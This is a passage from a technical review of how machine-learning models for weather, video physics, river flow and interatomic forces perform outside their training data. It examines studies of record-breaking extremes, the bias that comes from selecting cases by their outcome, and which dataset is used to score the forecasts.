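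The networks trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better. Those trained without strong Pacific storms predicted strengthening for every Category 5 storm tested in the Western Pacific, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on all the data. The networks trained without strong Atlantic storms likewise predicted that Atlantic storms would strengthen. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs contain indirect information about location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

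The Pacific result also helps separate the effect of a narrow range of training data from the effect of having few examples. Removing the Pacific storms deleted about half of the strong tropical storms, and the forecasts got somewhat worse. Removing every strong storm left the networks unable to forecast one. The networks needed some examples of strong storms with the same mechanism, wherever those storms occurred. This supports the earlier argument that researchers should measure data density in the features that matter for the task. Here, a storm's mechanism matters more than its pressure or its ocean.

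### Dubai's record rainfall

In April 2024, a storm dropped an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours over a square 100 km wide around Dubai. Three AI weather models, GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi, had been trained on data in which the 12-hour average for that area never exceeded 33 mm. Yet GraphCast and AIFS predicted a peak of more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and place right, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm.

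*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares two explanations for the successes. The models could have extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai, or learned from equally strong storms in other regions (translocation).

They searched the training data between 20 and 50 degrees north for storms with the same mechanism and found many that had brought at least as much rain as the Dubai storm. Around Dubai, neither the wind nor the humidity was unprecedented on its own, but together they carried more moisture northward than in any earlier storm there. The training data contained similar combinations elsewhere in the same latitude band.

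The researchers also traced which parts of the globe affected a six-hour rainfall forecast for Dubai. In GraphCast and AIFS, the forecast depended partly on conditions thousands of kilometres away. They take this as support for translocation but acknowledge that it isn't proof. The support seems weak, because the test shows which parts of today's weather affect the forecast, not which past storms shaped the network's weights. A network that applies the same weights everywhere could learn from distant storms even if each forecast used only local weather.

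Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on altered data and report no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms. The cyclone experiment was convincing because its model was trained from scratch without the strong storms, but they lacked the resources to retrain GraphCast or AIFS that way. The Dubai study therefore shows that translocation is plausible, but it is weaker evidence that translocation happened.

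FuXi's forecast shows that having similar storms elsewhere in the data isn't always enough for a good forecast. The researchers also found that forecasts of the world's most extreme rainfall were poor, even when it was within the range of the global training data. They attribute this partly to the small number of examples and partly to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. Spectral bias smooths out sharp peaks of rain, and adding more examples would not necessarily correct it.

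*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) concludes that a weather record at one location may not be new to a model trained on data from the whole globe. This is one reason for caution about forecasts of record-breaking weather. *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes the claim that AI models generally fail at such forecasts.

### Videos of moving balls

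The atmosphere is so complicated that strong storms might involve processes that can't be inferred from weak ones. Simulated mechanics rules this out, because the researcher writes the laws and keeps them the same throughout.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators on three simple scenes: a ball moving sideways at a constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball with a sideways speed falling under gravity. They trained from scratch so that no earlier training could affect the results. Each generator received the first three frames of a 32-frame video, which are enough to work out the ball's speed, and had to generate the rest. The researchers then tested the generators on balls whose size, speed or both lay outside the training range.

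For the ball at constant speed, the smallest generator, trained on 30,000 videos, had an average speed error of 0.022 inside the training range. The large one, trained on 3 million, had an error of 0.012, which is nearly perfect because measuring speeds from the true videos gives an error of 0.010. Outside the range, the large generator's error was 0.427, about 36 times higher, even though it only had to learn that the ball keeps moving at the same speed.

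More data of the same kind didn't reliably help. Outside the training range, a medium-sized generator had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. Making the generator larger didn't consistently help either. A hundred times more examples improved predictions inside the range but left those outside it poor, which fits well with the distinction between having too few examples and having examples from too narrow a range.

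The generators also seemed to copy the nearest training case instead of applying a rule. When the researchers trained them only on videos of fast balls, with mirrored copies so that balls moved in both directions, a slow ball in a test video could suddenly reverse direction. No law of motion explains this, but a generator that matches the slow ball to a fast one from training could pick one moving the opposite way. This failure is at the low end of the range, which the storm experiments didn't test.

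Which training case is nearest depends on which features the generator weights most heavily. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator shown a red square could turn it into a ball, keeping the colour and changing the shape. Kang, Yue and colleagues used comparisons like this to rank colour as most important, followed by size, speed and shape. A generator that matches cases by colour before speed can match an object to a training case that moves very differently.

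The models handled new combinations of familiar things better than new values. In another experiment, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible sets. The researchers kept 10 sets for testing and trained on up to 60 others. As the training data grew from 6 sets (600,000 videos) to 60 sets (6 million videos), the share of test videos that looked physically wrong fell from 67% to 10%. This improvement may owe more to the variety of sets than to the number of videos. In the experiments with single balls, adding videos without widening the range of values had no consistent effect on errors outside that range.

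### More and less water than in training

Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACWM-Phys*, trained networks to predict a video from its first frame and a list of a robot's movements. In one scene, the robot tilted a cup to pour water, and some test videos had much less or much more water than in training. The network usually got the cup's movement right, but it sometimes underestimated the amount of water, and part of the liquid disappeared from the video.

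The researchers also trained networks on half and on a quarter of the videos, so the effect of having less data can be compared with the effect of going outside the training range. The table gives the mean squared pixel error, in thousandths, for pouring water and for pushing cubes across a tabletop. For the cubes, the tests outside the range used positions or numbers of cubes that were absent from the training videos.

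| Share of training videos | Water, inside | Water, outside | Cubes, inside | Cubes, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.63 | 3.49 | 2.92 | 2.95 |
| 50% | 2.79 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.98 |
| 25% | 3.88 | 4.69 | 5.32 | 5.89 |

For the water, training on four times as many videos reduced the errors inside and outside the training range by about 1.2 each, so the gap between them stayed between 0.8 and 0.9. The amount of data and its range therefore had separate effects, as in the experiments with balls. For the cubes, more examples from inside the range reduced the gap from 0.57 to 0.03. This may be because a cube moves the same way near the edge of the table as in the middle, whereas a different amount of water changes both the picture and the way the liquid flows.

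Xue and colleagues report one average across the tests with less water and the tests with more, so readers can't tell whether the predictions were pulled toward the middle or which end was harder.

The same study used two other scenes to test networks slightly outside the training range. A network trained on ropes between 2 and 2.8 metres long had to predict how a pusher would bend a 3.1-metre rope. Its error in the moving parts of the picture was about five times higher than inside the range, and it drew the rope too straight. When a robot arm had to reach farther than in training, the ordinary pixel error was 4.6 times higher.

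Larger networks did better with the robot arm, unlike in the experiments with balls, where size brought no consistent improvement. Increasing the number of adjustable weights from about 200 million to 800 million reduced the error by 19% inside the training range and by 32% outside it. But even the largest network's error was nearly four times higher outside the range than inside.

### Pretrained models and pendulums of new lengths

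*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) provides evidence that learned models can sometimes extrapolate. Li, Wang and colleagues took six video generators already trained on large collections of videos and trained them further on simulated lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training lamps had five lengths, from 0.81 to 1.51 metres. The tests included a shorter lamp of 0.70 metres and a longer one of 1.76 metres.

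A longer pendulum swings more slowly. For small swings, the time for a complete swing is 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The training lamps took between 1.8 and 2.5 seconds, while the shorter test lamp took 1.7 and the longer one 2.7. The researchers calculated the lamp's length in each generated video from its swing time. If the generator copied its nearest training case, this calculation would give 0.81 metres for the short lamp and 1.51 metres for the long one.

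Three of the six generators, Wan, Hunyuan and Helios, produced lengths outside the training range, on the correct side, in every test. Cosmos did so in at least 33 of 36 tests. Wan was the most accurate, with a typical error of at most 6.3%, whereas the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. The researchers had also given the generators a false number for the length, so these four must have estimated it from the picture.

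Li and colleagues then trained two smaller networks on videos of the same lamps, without first training them on other videos. These networks had the lowest errors inside the training range, about half of Wan's. But they did worst at the new lengths, where they passed the correct end of the range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests.

The smaller networks in the same study often failed where they had no training examples, but they could learn from rare ones. A real pendulum takes longer over a wide swing than a narrow one, about 7% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. Only 1% of the training clips contained swings wider than 45 degrees, yet both smaller networks and five of the six pretrained generators reproduced the slowing when given two seconds of motion.

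How far this contradicts the experiments with balls depends on what was in the pretrained generators' earlier training data. Lamps, swings and clocks appear in many ordinary videos, and some of them presumably hang from shorter or longer cords than those in the simulation. The generators' full training data was therefore much broader than the lamp videos. None of the generators produced a normal swing in 60 test scenes before the extra training, so they weren't simply repeating what they could already do. But they may have learned earlier how length relates to the speed of a swing, and needed the lamp videos only to apply it. If so, their success resembles FourCastNet's success in an ocean whose strong storms had been left out of its training data.

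### A generator that produced withheld storms

StormGen, a network that generates rainfall, seems to contradict the cyclone experiment more directly. It takes the first hours of rain in a storm and a description of the storm the user wants, and produces several possible versions of the rest. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained it on hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas.

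To test StormGen on extremes, they set a boundary on combinations of duration and peak rainfall and withheld all 96 storm periods beyond it, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then produced 32 continuations for each withheld period, given the early rainfall and an instruction to make the storm extreme, but not the actual duration or intensity. For a typical withheld storm, about 11 of the 32 came within a factor of 1.25 of both the actual duration and the actual peak. For a storm that lasted 40 hours and peaked at 80 mm an hour, a continuation had to last 32 to 50 hours and peak at 64 to 100 mm an hour. The success rate did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

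The generated storms also tended to be too wet. Given one hour of Harvey's rain, StormGen produced 64 continuations. Their median rainfall over the next day in two Houston watersheds was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. One continuation in ten exceeded about 460 mm.

These results need independent confirmation. Tsao and colleagues do not describe the exclusion test in their preprint's methods supplement or give a simpler method's score on the withheld storms. In a separate comparison with another rainfall model, the supplement labels the forecasts "constructed examples" rather than measured results. For a flood experiment, they used altered historical storms instead of StormGen's output.

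Even if the figures are right, generating a plausible extreme storm is easier than forecasting a particular one. A generator succeeds if some of its versions resemble the real storm, but a forecaster must also predict whether the coming storm will be extreme. StormGen's instructions included that information. If one storm in fifty is extreme, a system that always predicted an extreme storm would catch every one but raise 49 false alarms for each. The exclusion test contained only extreme storms, so it could not measure false alarms.

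But the easier standard does not fully explain why StormGen succeeded and FourCastNet failed, because FourCastNet's forecasts did not include the real outcome even as a possibility. When it was trained without strong storms, none of its forecasts of the 20 test storms realistically reproduced the observed minimum pressure. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

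Some of the remaining difference may come from how the systems make their predictions. FourCastNet predicts six hours ahead and uses each prediction as the input for the next, so if it slightly weakens a storm at each step, the errors add up. Its forecasts of a storm differed only because of small changes in the starting weather and the network's initial weights. StormGen generates all the future hours together and starts each forecast from new random noise, which gives it a wider spread of outcomes.

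The boundary that Tsao and colleagues chose may also have made their test easier. It excluded extreme combinations of duration and intensity, not every long storm or every intense one. If the training data include a 60-hour storm with moderate rain and a 10-hour storm with a very intense peak, a 60-hour storm with an equally intense peak could lie beyond the boundary even though neither value is new. The experiments with falling objects suggest that networks handle new combinations better than new values. FourCastNet was tested on new values, because every Category 5 storm had a lower pressure than any tropical storm in its edited training set.

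Tsao and colleagues recommend using the generated storms to test flood defences, but say that the storms' frequency and size need correcting before anyone uses them to estimate how often such storms occur. Researchers could test whether StormGen can also forecast by removing all rainfall above a fixed peak from its training data, then giving it the opening hours of ordinary and extreme storms without saying which were which. They could then count the extremes it predicted and the false alarms it raised.

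## Weather, flood and materials models facing unprecedented conditions

Weather keeps breaking records, so forecast models in use are regularly applied to values outside their historical data, even when no one has edited that data. Some weather centres already use AI models, and in 2026 researchers disagreed about how well these models forecast a record heatwave or windstorm. Networks that predict river flow or the forces between atoms also go wrong under unprecedented conditions, but for different reasons.

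### Records in heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells, each a quarter of a degree wide. For every cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any later value beyond these limits as a record, and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

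Each cell and time counts separately, so one heatwave can contribute many records in neighbouring cells. The limits are also set for each cell and month, so a mild January afternoon can break a heat record and still be cooler than an ordinary day in July.

The researchers compared the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. HRES calculates the weather from physical equations, which apply whether or not the weather breaks a historical record. The AI models learned only from past weather, mostly from the same years that defined the records. All four models give a single value for each place and time.

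Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly every lead time. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in the first few days. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for 2018.

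The AI models' forecasts were too moderate at both extremes, too cool during heat records and too warm during cold records. In two-day forecasts, the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES had nearly the same error on cold records whatever the margin, and underestimated heat and wind only slightly. The AI models also predicted too few records and tended to miss the same ones.

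Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI forecasts behave as if they were softly capped near the most extreme training value, much like FourCastNet's forecasts, which levelled off when the model was trained without strong storms. They attributed the difference from HRES to its physical equations. But a local record, like the Dubai storm, may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data, so the errors on records may not have the same cause as FourCastNet's.

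### Why choosing cases by outcome makes forecasts look timid

Part of this pattern would appear even if every forecast were the correct average of the possible outcomes. Suppose each day's temperature is equally likely to be 33 or 37 degrees, and nobody can predict which. A model trained to minimise squared error should forecast 35, the average. If an evaluator keeps only the days that reached 37, every forecast is two degrees too low, even though 35 was the best forecast the model could have made.

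*Beyond the record* gives the general proof. Let μ be the average outcome given everything the forecaster knows. Across all outcomes, the average error of forecasting μ is zero. An evaluator who keeps only outcomes above some threshold discards the lower ones, so the rest average more than μ and the forecast looks too low. Raising the threshold removes the lowest of the remaining outcomes, so for any given forecast the shortfall grows or stays the same.

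The effect can be large. Suppose temperatures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and an ideal average forecast has a correlation of 0.9 with them. The forecasts then vary less than the temperatures, with a standard deviation of 0.9. When the temperature is 3 standard deviations above the mean, the forecasts average 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43, which is 0.57 too low. At 4 standard deviations, they average 0.76 too low. The shortfall grows in proportion to the temperature's distance from the mean, even though nothing caps the forecasts. At the cold end, the forecasts are too warm by the same amounts.

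Dividing these forecasts by 0.9 would make them vary as much as the weather. This would add no information, but it would change the scores.

| | Ideal average | Same forecasts divided by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast when the outcome is 3 | 2.43 | 2.70 |
| Average squared error when the outcome is 3 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Average squared error over all outcomes | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Forecasts above 3, per 100,000 | 43 | 135 |

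The stretched forecasts are slightly worse overall but much better on extreme outcomes. Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal between the AI models and HRES. Outcomes above 3 occur 135 times in 100,000, and the ideal average also predicts fewer than a third as many.

The reversal in the weather data may still have a different cause. HRES simulates one possible future. A future drawn at random from all the possibilities would also fall short by 0.57 on average, and its errors would scatter more than those of the ideal average. So simulating a single future doesn't by itself explain the smaller errors on records. HRES must also contain useful information about them, or the comparison must favour it in some other way.

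Zhang and colleagues tested for this problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. They took cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one followed. Choosing cases by forecast removes the unfairness. In the example, outcomes average 3 when the ideal average is 3, but only 2.7 when the stretched forecast is 3. If HRES had merely made more extreme forecasts, it should have done worse on this test. It still had the smaller errors, although there were far fewer cases.

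They also varied the threshold at which a forecast counted as predicting a record. For any given share of records caught, a larger proportion of HRES's alarms than of GraphCast's were correct. Stretching alone would not produce this advantage either, because changing the threshold would cancel the effect of stretching. These checks make it hard to attribute the whole result to selection, but they don't show how much of it depends on the data used to represent the true weather.

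### Bold forecasts and cautious ones

A forecast that always underestimates extremes can still be informative. If a model regularly forecasts 38 degrees for days that reach 40, a user who knows this can correct for it.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), Biegert, Allen and colleagues measured this kind of information. For each model and place, they looked at which outcomes followed low and high forecasts in 2020. They then used this record to turn each forecast into probabilities, requiring only that a higher forecast never make high outcomes less likely. The ideal average and the stretched version in the example would get the same score after this step.

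They scored GraphCast, FuXi, Pangu-Weather and HRES on monthly records of temperature, wind speed, air pressure and rainfall, although Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast rainfall. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. This is strong evidence that its forecasts contain information about records, but a forecaster could not have achieved this score at the time, because the conversion used the outcomes of 2020 to correct the forecasts for 2020. When Biegert and colleagues learned corrections for Pangu-Weather and HRES from 2018 and 2019 instead, the ranking mostly held for the highest and lowest 1% of values. The loss from using older data generally grew at more extreme thresholds.

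In October, Zhang and some of the same researchers studied how the choice of score affects the ranking. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 2022 forecasts from HRES with those from operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another AI model, Aurora. All four started from the same estimates of the weather, and the researchers scored them against those estimates.

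HRES generally had the smallest errors on records that occurred, as in the original study. It no longer had a consistent lead after the forecasts were converted to probabilities. It did worst at longer lead times when measured by a squared error that also counts false alarms.

The table shows why, using their miss and false-alarm rates for forecasts one to ten days ahead. It lists the number of correct predictions and false alarms per 100 records that occurred.

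| Model | Heat, correct | Heat, false | Cold, correct | Cold, false | Wind, correct | Wind, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 99 | 51 | 43 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

HRES caught more records of every type but also raised more false alarms. A score calculated only on records that occurred leaves out those false alarms. The score that ranked HRES last favours models with few false alarms, since it penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. Neither weighting suits every user. A city may accept several false alarms when the response is to open cooling centres, but not when it is to order an evacuation.

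Biegert and colleagues also measured separately how well each model distinguished extreme cases and how well it estimated their size. The models distinguished extremes about equally well, except for Pangu-Weather, which was less informative. Most of the difference in their scores came from forecasting extremes too often or too rarely, an error that statistical correction can reduce. But someone who relies on an uncorrected AI forecast would still miss most records.

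### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Weather centres also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents different possible futures, because a single forecast can't show how likely a record is. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the current record, the estimated probability of breaking it is 20%. Newer AI models can produce ensembles too. Researchers train these models to represent the range of outcomes, so they need not smooth extremes away.

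Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same historical weather. Two studies tested this by comparing the models' forecasts for 2022 with those of the European Centre's physical ensemble. Both used scores that also count cases where no record occurred. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if a record occurs and 0.04 if not. A related score adds up the same calculation for every temperature beyond the old record, so it also reflects how accurately the forecast predicted the size of the record.

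*Beyond the record* used this broader score to test four AI ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. It defined records as the monthly extremes in ERA5 from 1979 to 2021. In forecasts two days ahead, all four beat the physical ensemble, by 18% to 34% for heat records and 34% to 41% for cold records. Ten days ahead, their advantage narrowed to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

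The results for wind were less consistent. In forecasts two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were 16% to 19% better than the physical ensemble, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse.

The study then raised the threshold further beyond the old record, measuring the distance in units of the year-to-year variation in that month's most extreme value. If the AI models' forecasts were capped near the old record, their advantage should have shrunk as the threshold rose, but for heat it grew. At two units beyond the record, all four models were 55% to 62% better than the physical ensemble two days ahead. For wind, ArchesWeatherGen outperformed the ensemble at every threshold and lead time. U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 also did better two days ahead, but ten days ahead they were about 5% worse on the records broken by the largest margins.

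Two facts make the growing advantage for heat less impressive. Only 28 combinations of place and time in 2022 broke a heat record by two units or more, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. The physical ensemble also assigned such records about eight times as much total probability as their frequency justified, so a model could beat it mainly by raising fewer false alarms.

Two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from cases in which no record occurred. On records that did occur, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physical ensemble's, and on the deepest ones 18% worse. The 3% and 18% figures have the same selection problem as the original study, so they don't prove that the model was deficient. On the deepest cold records that occurred, however, WeatherNext 2 did better. Its average error beyond the threshold was 0.38 degrees, compared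 with 0.74 for the physical ensemble.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared heat forecasts from WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast, with those from the physical ensemble. The forecasts ran up to five days ahead on a finer grid. Three days ahead, the Brier score for heat records was 24% better for WeatherNext 2 and 21% better for WeatherGen than for the physical ensemble. A statistical correction learned from the physical ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019 improved the ensemble's score by 14%, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

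Some heat records were hotter than every forecast in an ensemble. Depending on the lead time, this happened for 39% to 45% of records with the physical ensemble, 11% to 21% with WeatherGen and 9% to 17% with WeatherNext 2. The corrected physical ensemble did as well as the AI models on this measure, at 9% to 16%. Its original forecasts were too close together, and spreading them out was enough to include most of the missed records.

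For London on 19 July 2022, for example, every forecast in the physical ensemble was too cool, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. But the AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

### Which data count as the weather

Researchers score forecasts against estimates such as ERA5 because nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell. The studies disagree partly because they use different estimates. ERA5 comes from an older version of the European Centre's model with a grid spacing of about 31 km. HRES-fc0, the starting point of each HRES forecast, comes from newer versions with a spacing of about 9 km.

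ERA5 and HRES-fc0 often differ on whether a record occurred. Using the same historical limits for both, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both. They differ especially along coasts and in mountains, where the finer HRES model captures local temperature variations that ERA5 smooths out.

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. This is standard practice, because each model starts from the corresponding estimate. *Beyond the record* shows how much the choice of estimate matters by scoring the same 2020 forecasts against each one, on a coarser grid and with records identified in ERA5. The table gives typical errors two days ahead, in degrees for temperature and metres per second for wind.

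| Records | Scored against | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| Heat | HRES-fc0 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 |
| Cold | HRES-fc0 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Wind | HRES-fc0 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

Whether HRES or GraphCast has the smaller error on heat and cold depends on the estimate used to score them, but HRES has the smaller wind error either way. Scoring each model against its own estimate, as in the original comparison, gives HRES a clear lead on heat, with an error of 0.87 against GraphCast's 1.42. HRES's error on heat is even lower than its error of 0.96 over all temperatures. A likely reason is that the records were selected using ERA5, while HRES was scored against HRES-fc0, whose values were often less extreme, so selection by outcome affected HRES less than GraphCast.

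Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and ran a second comparison, using HRES-fc0 both to identify the records and to supply the values. HRES still outperformed GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which were tested in versions suited to operational use. The setup should have helped GraphCast, because this version had additional training on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which included the test year 2020. Scoring against different estimates therefore can't explain the whole result.

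The check on selection by outcome used the operational version of GraphCast, and *Beyond the record* repeated it with the version that starts from ERA5. The repeat covered 1,716 cases in which both GraphCast and HRES forecast a heat record two days ahead. Measured against ERA5, GraphCast's typical error was 1.07 degrees and HRES's was 1.31. Measured against HRES-fc0, GraphCast's was 1.09 and HRES's was 0.90. The check removes the unfairness of selecting by outcome, but it is weakened because which model is more accurate still depends on which temperature estimate is used.

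The AI ensembles' results also depend on which dataset they are scored against. ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, which were trained on ERA5, generally lost their advantage at the heat-record boundary when the study scored them against HRES-fc0, though they usually regained it at higher thresholds. Wessel and colleagues found that models trained further on HRES-fc0 clearly beat the physical ensemble when scored against HRES-fc0 but had mixed results against ERA5.

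Weather stations offer a more independent test, although both estimates use station measurements. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 stations and defined records from each station's own history. On heat records, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than the physical ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. The temperature exceeded every forecast in the AI ensembles for 50% to 52% of station records, and every forecast in the physical ensemble for 62% to 63%. The AI advantage on heat in 2022 therefore seems real, but all these ensembles missed many local records.

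### Winds in tropical cyclones

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. Their 2025 comparison included FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2) and an operational version of GenCast. They scored the predicted paths by how much probability each ensemble assigned to the storm's actual position.

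FGN did better than the physical ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast on 78%. FGN also located the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately. Its advantage over the physical ensemble was larger around cyclones than over the whole globe, which suggests that learned models do not generally fail in extreme weather.

FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate peak winds for the first several days, whereas the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The choice of storms doesn't explain this difference, because selecting those that reached hurricane strength makes any forecast look too weak, and all three systems were tested on the same storms.

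The training data offer a better explanation. ERA5 underestimates the maximum winds of cyclones, and it fell further below HRES-fc0 than either AI model did. Both models trained first on ERA5 and then on HRES-fc0, but their wind speeds remained close to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the earlier training still influences the forecasts. If so, the models learned from data that underestimated storm winds, and adding more years of ERA5 would repeat the error.

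### What remains of the original claim

The evidence suggests that AI models that forecast a single value predict too few records and make them too mild. Zhang and colleagues found this in forecasts for 2018 and 2020, and the later study with Biegert found too few predicted records in 2022. For wind, HRES had the smaller error on observed records under every combination of estimates in *Beyond the record*. Warnings based on these models' uncorrected forecasts are therefore likely to miss many records.

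It is much less certain that models have a hard limit near the training record. When cases are selected because they broke a record, even an ideal average forecast would have errors that grow with the margin by which the record was broken. AI ensembles can also give useful probabilities for heat beyond old records. This doesn't prove that they can extrapolate in general, because similar heat may have occurred elsewhere in the training data. The FourCastNet experiment is better evidence about extrapolation because it ruled out that possibility.

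The tests of AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind records also cover only one year. They provide little evidence about rainfall, where records may involve small, intense storms that these grids don't represent well. A more useful test would score the same ensembles against station measurements over many years and report separately their results on records unlike anything in the global training data.

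### River-flow networks with a ceiling

A river-flow network uses recent weather to predict how much water will leave a river basin. Baste and colleagues (2025) report that the output of such networks can saturate, so it stops keeping pace with heavier rain. This can happen in a common design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM).

An LSTM processes the weather one day at a time and updates a set of internal numbers that can represent conditions such as wet soil or melting snow. To produce an output, it passes each internal number through the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by a value between 0 and 1. In the usual design, the predicted flow is a weighted sum of these results plus a constant. The weights are fixed after training, so the prediction can't exceed the constant plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the constant is 1 and the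 weights are 4, −2 and 1, the limit is 8, however much rain falls.

A real network has many more weights, so its limit may be far above ordinary floods, but training doesn't guarantee this. The limit can even be lower than the largest flood in the training data, because a few rare floods add little to the average loss. The network may also underpredict floods well below the limit, because reaching the limit would require all its internal numbers to take their most favourable values at once.

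In river basins, the share of rain that becomes runoff often rises with rainfall. If the soil can absorb 50 mm of rain and the rest runs into the river, then 60 mm of rain produces 10 mm of runoff, 100 mm produces 50 mm, and 200 mm produces 150 mm. The share rises from 17% to 75%. A network that cannot predict more than 60 mm of runoff could reproduce the first two floods exactly and still underestimate the third by at least 90 mm.

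A researcher can test for this kind of failure by giving the network invented rainfall of any amount and checking whether the predicted flow keeps rising. Because this test doesn't involve picking out floods after they happen, selection by outcome can't explain the failure. Predicting a range of flows doesn't necessarily help. If the network calculates the middle and width of the range from the same bounded numbers, both are bounded too.

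Training on rivers with larger floods could raise the highest flow the network can predict, because it would need larger weights to reproduce those floods. Another option is to let the network adjust a hydrological model that conserves water. Such a model sends rain that neither evaporates nor stays in the soil into the river, so the predicted flow can keep rising with rainfall. The model still needs a good estimate of how much water the soil can hold, which may be difficult to get if no flood in the training data was large enough to saturate the soil.

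### Forces between atoms that are too weak

Materials scientists use interatomic potentials to simulate how atoms move. A potential gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms, and the slope of that energy gives the force on each atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers train neural networks to approximate them.

Many of the atomic arrangements in the training data are close to equilibrium, where the forces on the atoms balance. Deng and colleagues (2025) found that potentials trained on such data underestimate forces away from equilibrium. They call this softening, because the simulated material behaves as if its bonds were weaker.

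The error is hard to notice in the training data. Suppose a spring's true force is 10 times its displacement, but the model has learned 8 times. At a displacement of 0.01, the forces are 0.10 and 0.08, a difference of 0.02. At 0.3, they are 3.0 and 2.4, a difference of 0.6. The model is 20% too soft in both cases, but the squared error is 900 times larger at the greater displacement. If the training set is made up of small displacements, the mistake adds very little to the training loss.

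Many training procedures penalise large weights, which can also push the estimate in this direction by favouring weaker forces when the data are uninformative. For the spring, the fitted stiffness is the true stiffness multiplied by S/(S + λ), where S is the sum of the squared displacements in the training data and λ is the penalty strength. If S is four times λ, the fitted spring has 80% of the true stiffness. Making every displacement ten times larger, with the same number of examples, multiplies S by 100 and raises the figure to 99.8%. This is only a simple model of softening, but it shows how a narrow training range can produce forces that are consistently too weak rather than randomly wrong.

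When real atoms come very close together, the repulsive force between them grows much faster than the force in a compressed spring, so even a model with the right stiffness near equilibrium can underestimate it.

Small errors in energy can have large effects on a simulation. An atom moving between two sites in a crystal has to cross an energy barrier, and how often it does so depends exponentially on the barrier's height. At room temperature, underestimating a 0.5 electronvolt barrier as 0.4, a 20% error, makes the simulated atom cross nearly 50 times as often. A researcher using a potential that is too soft could conclude that a battery material conducts much better than it does.

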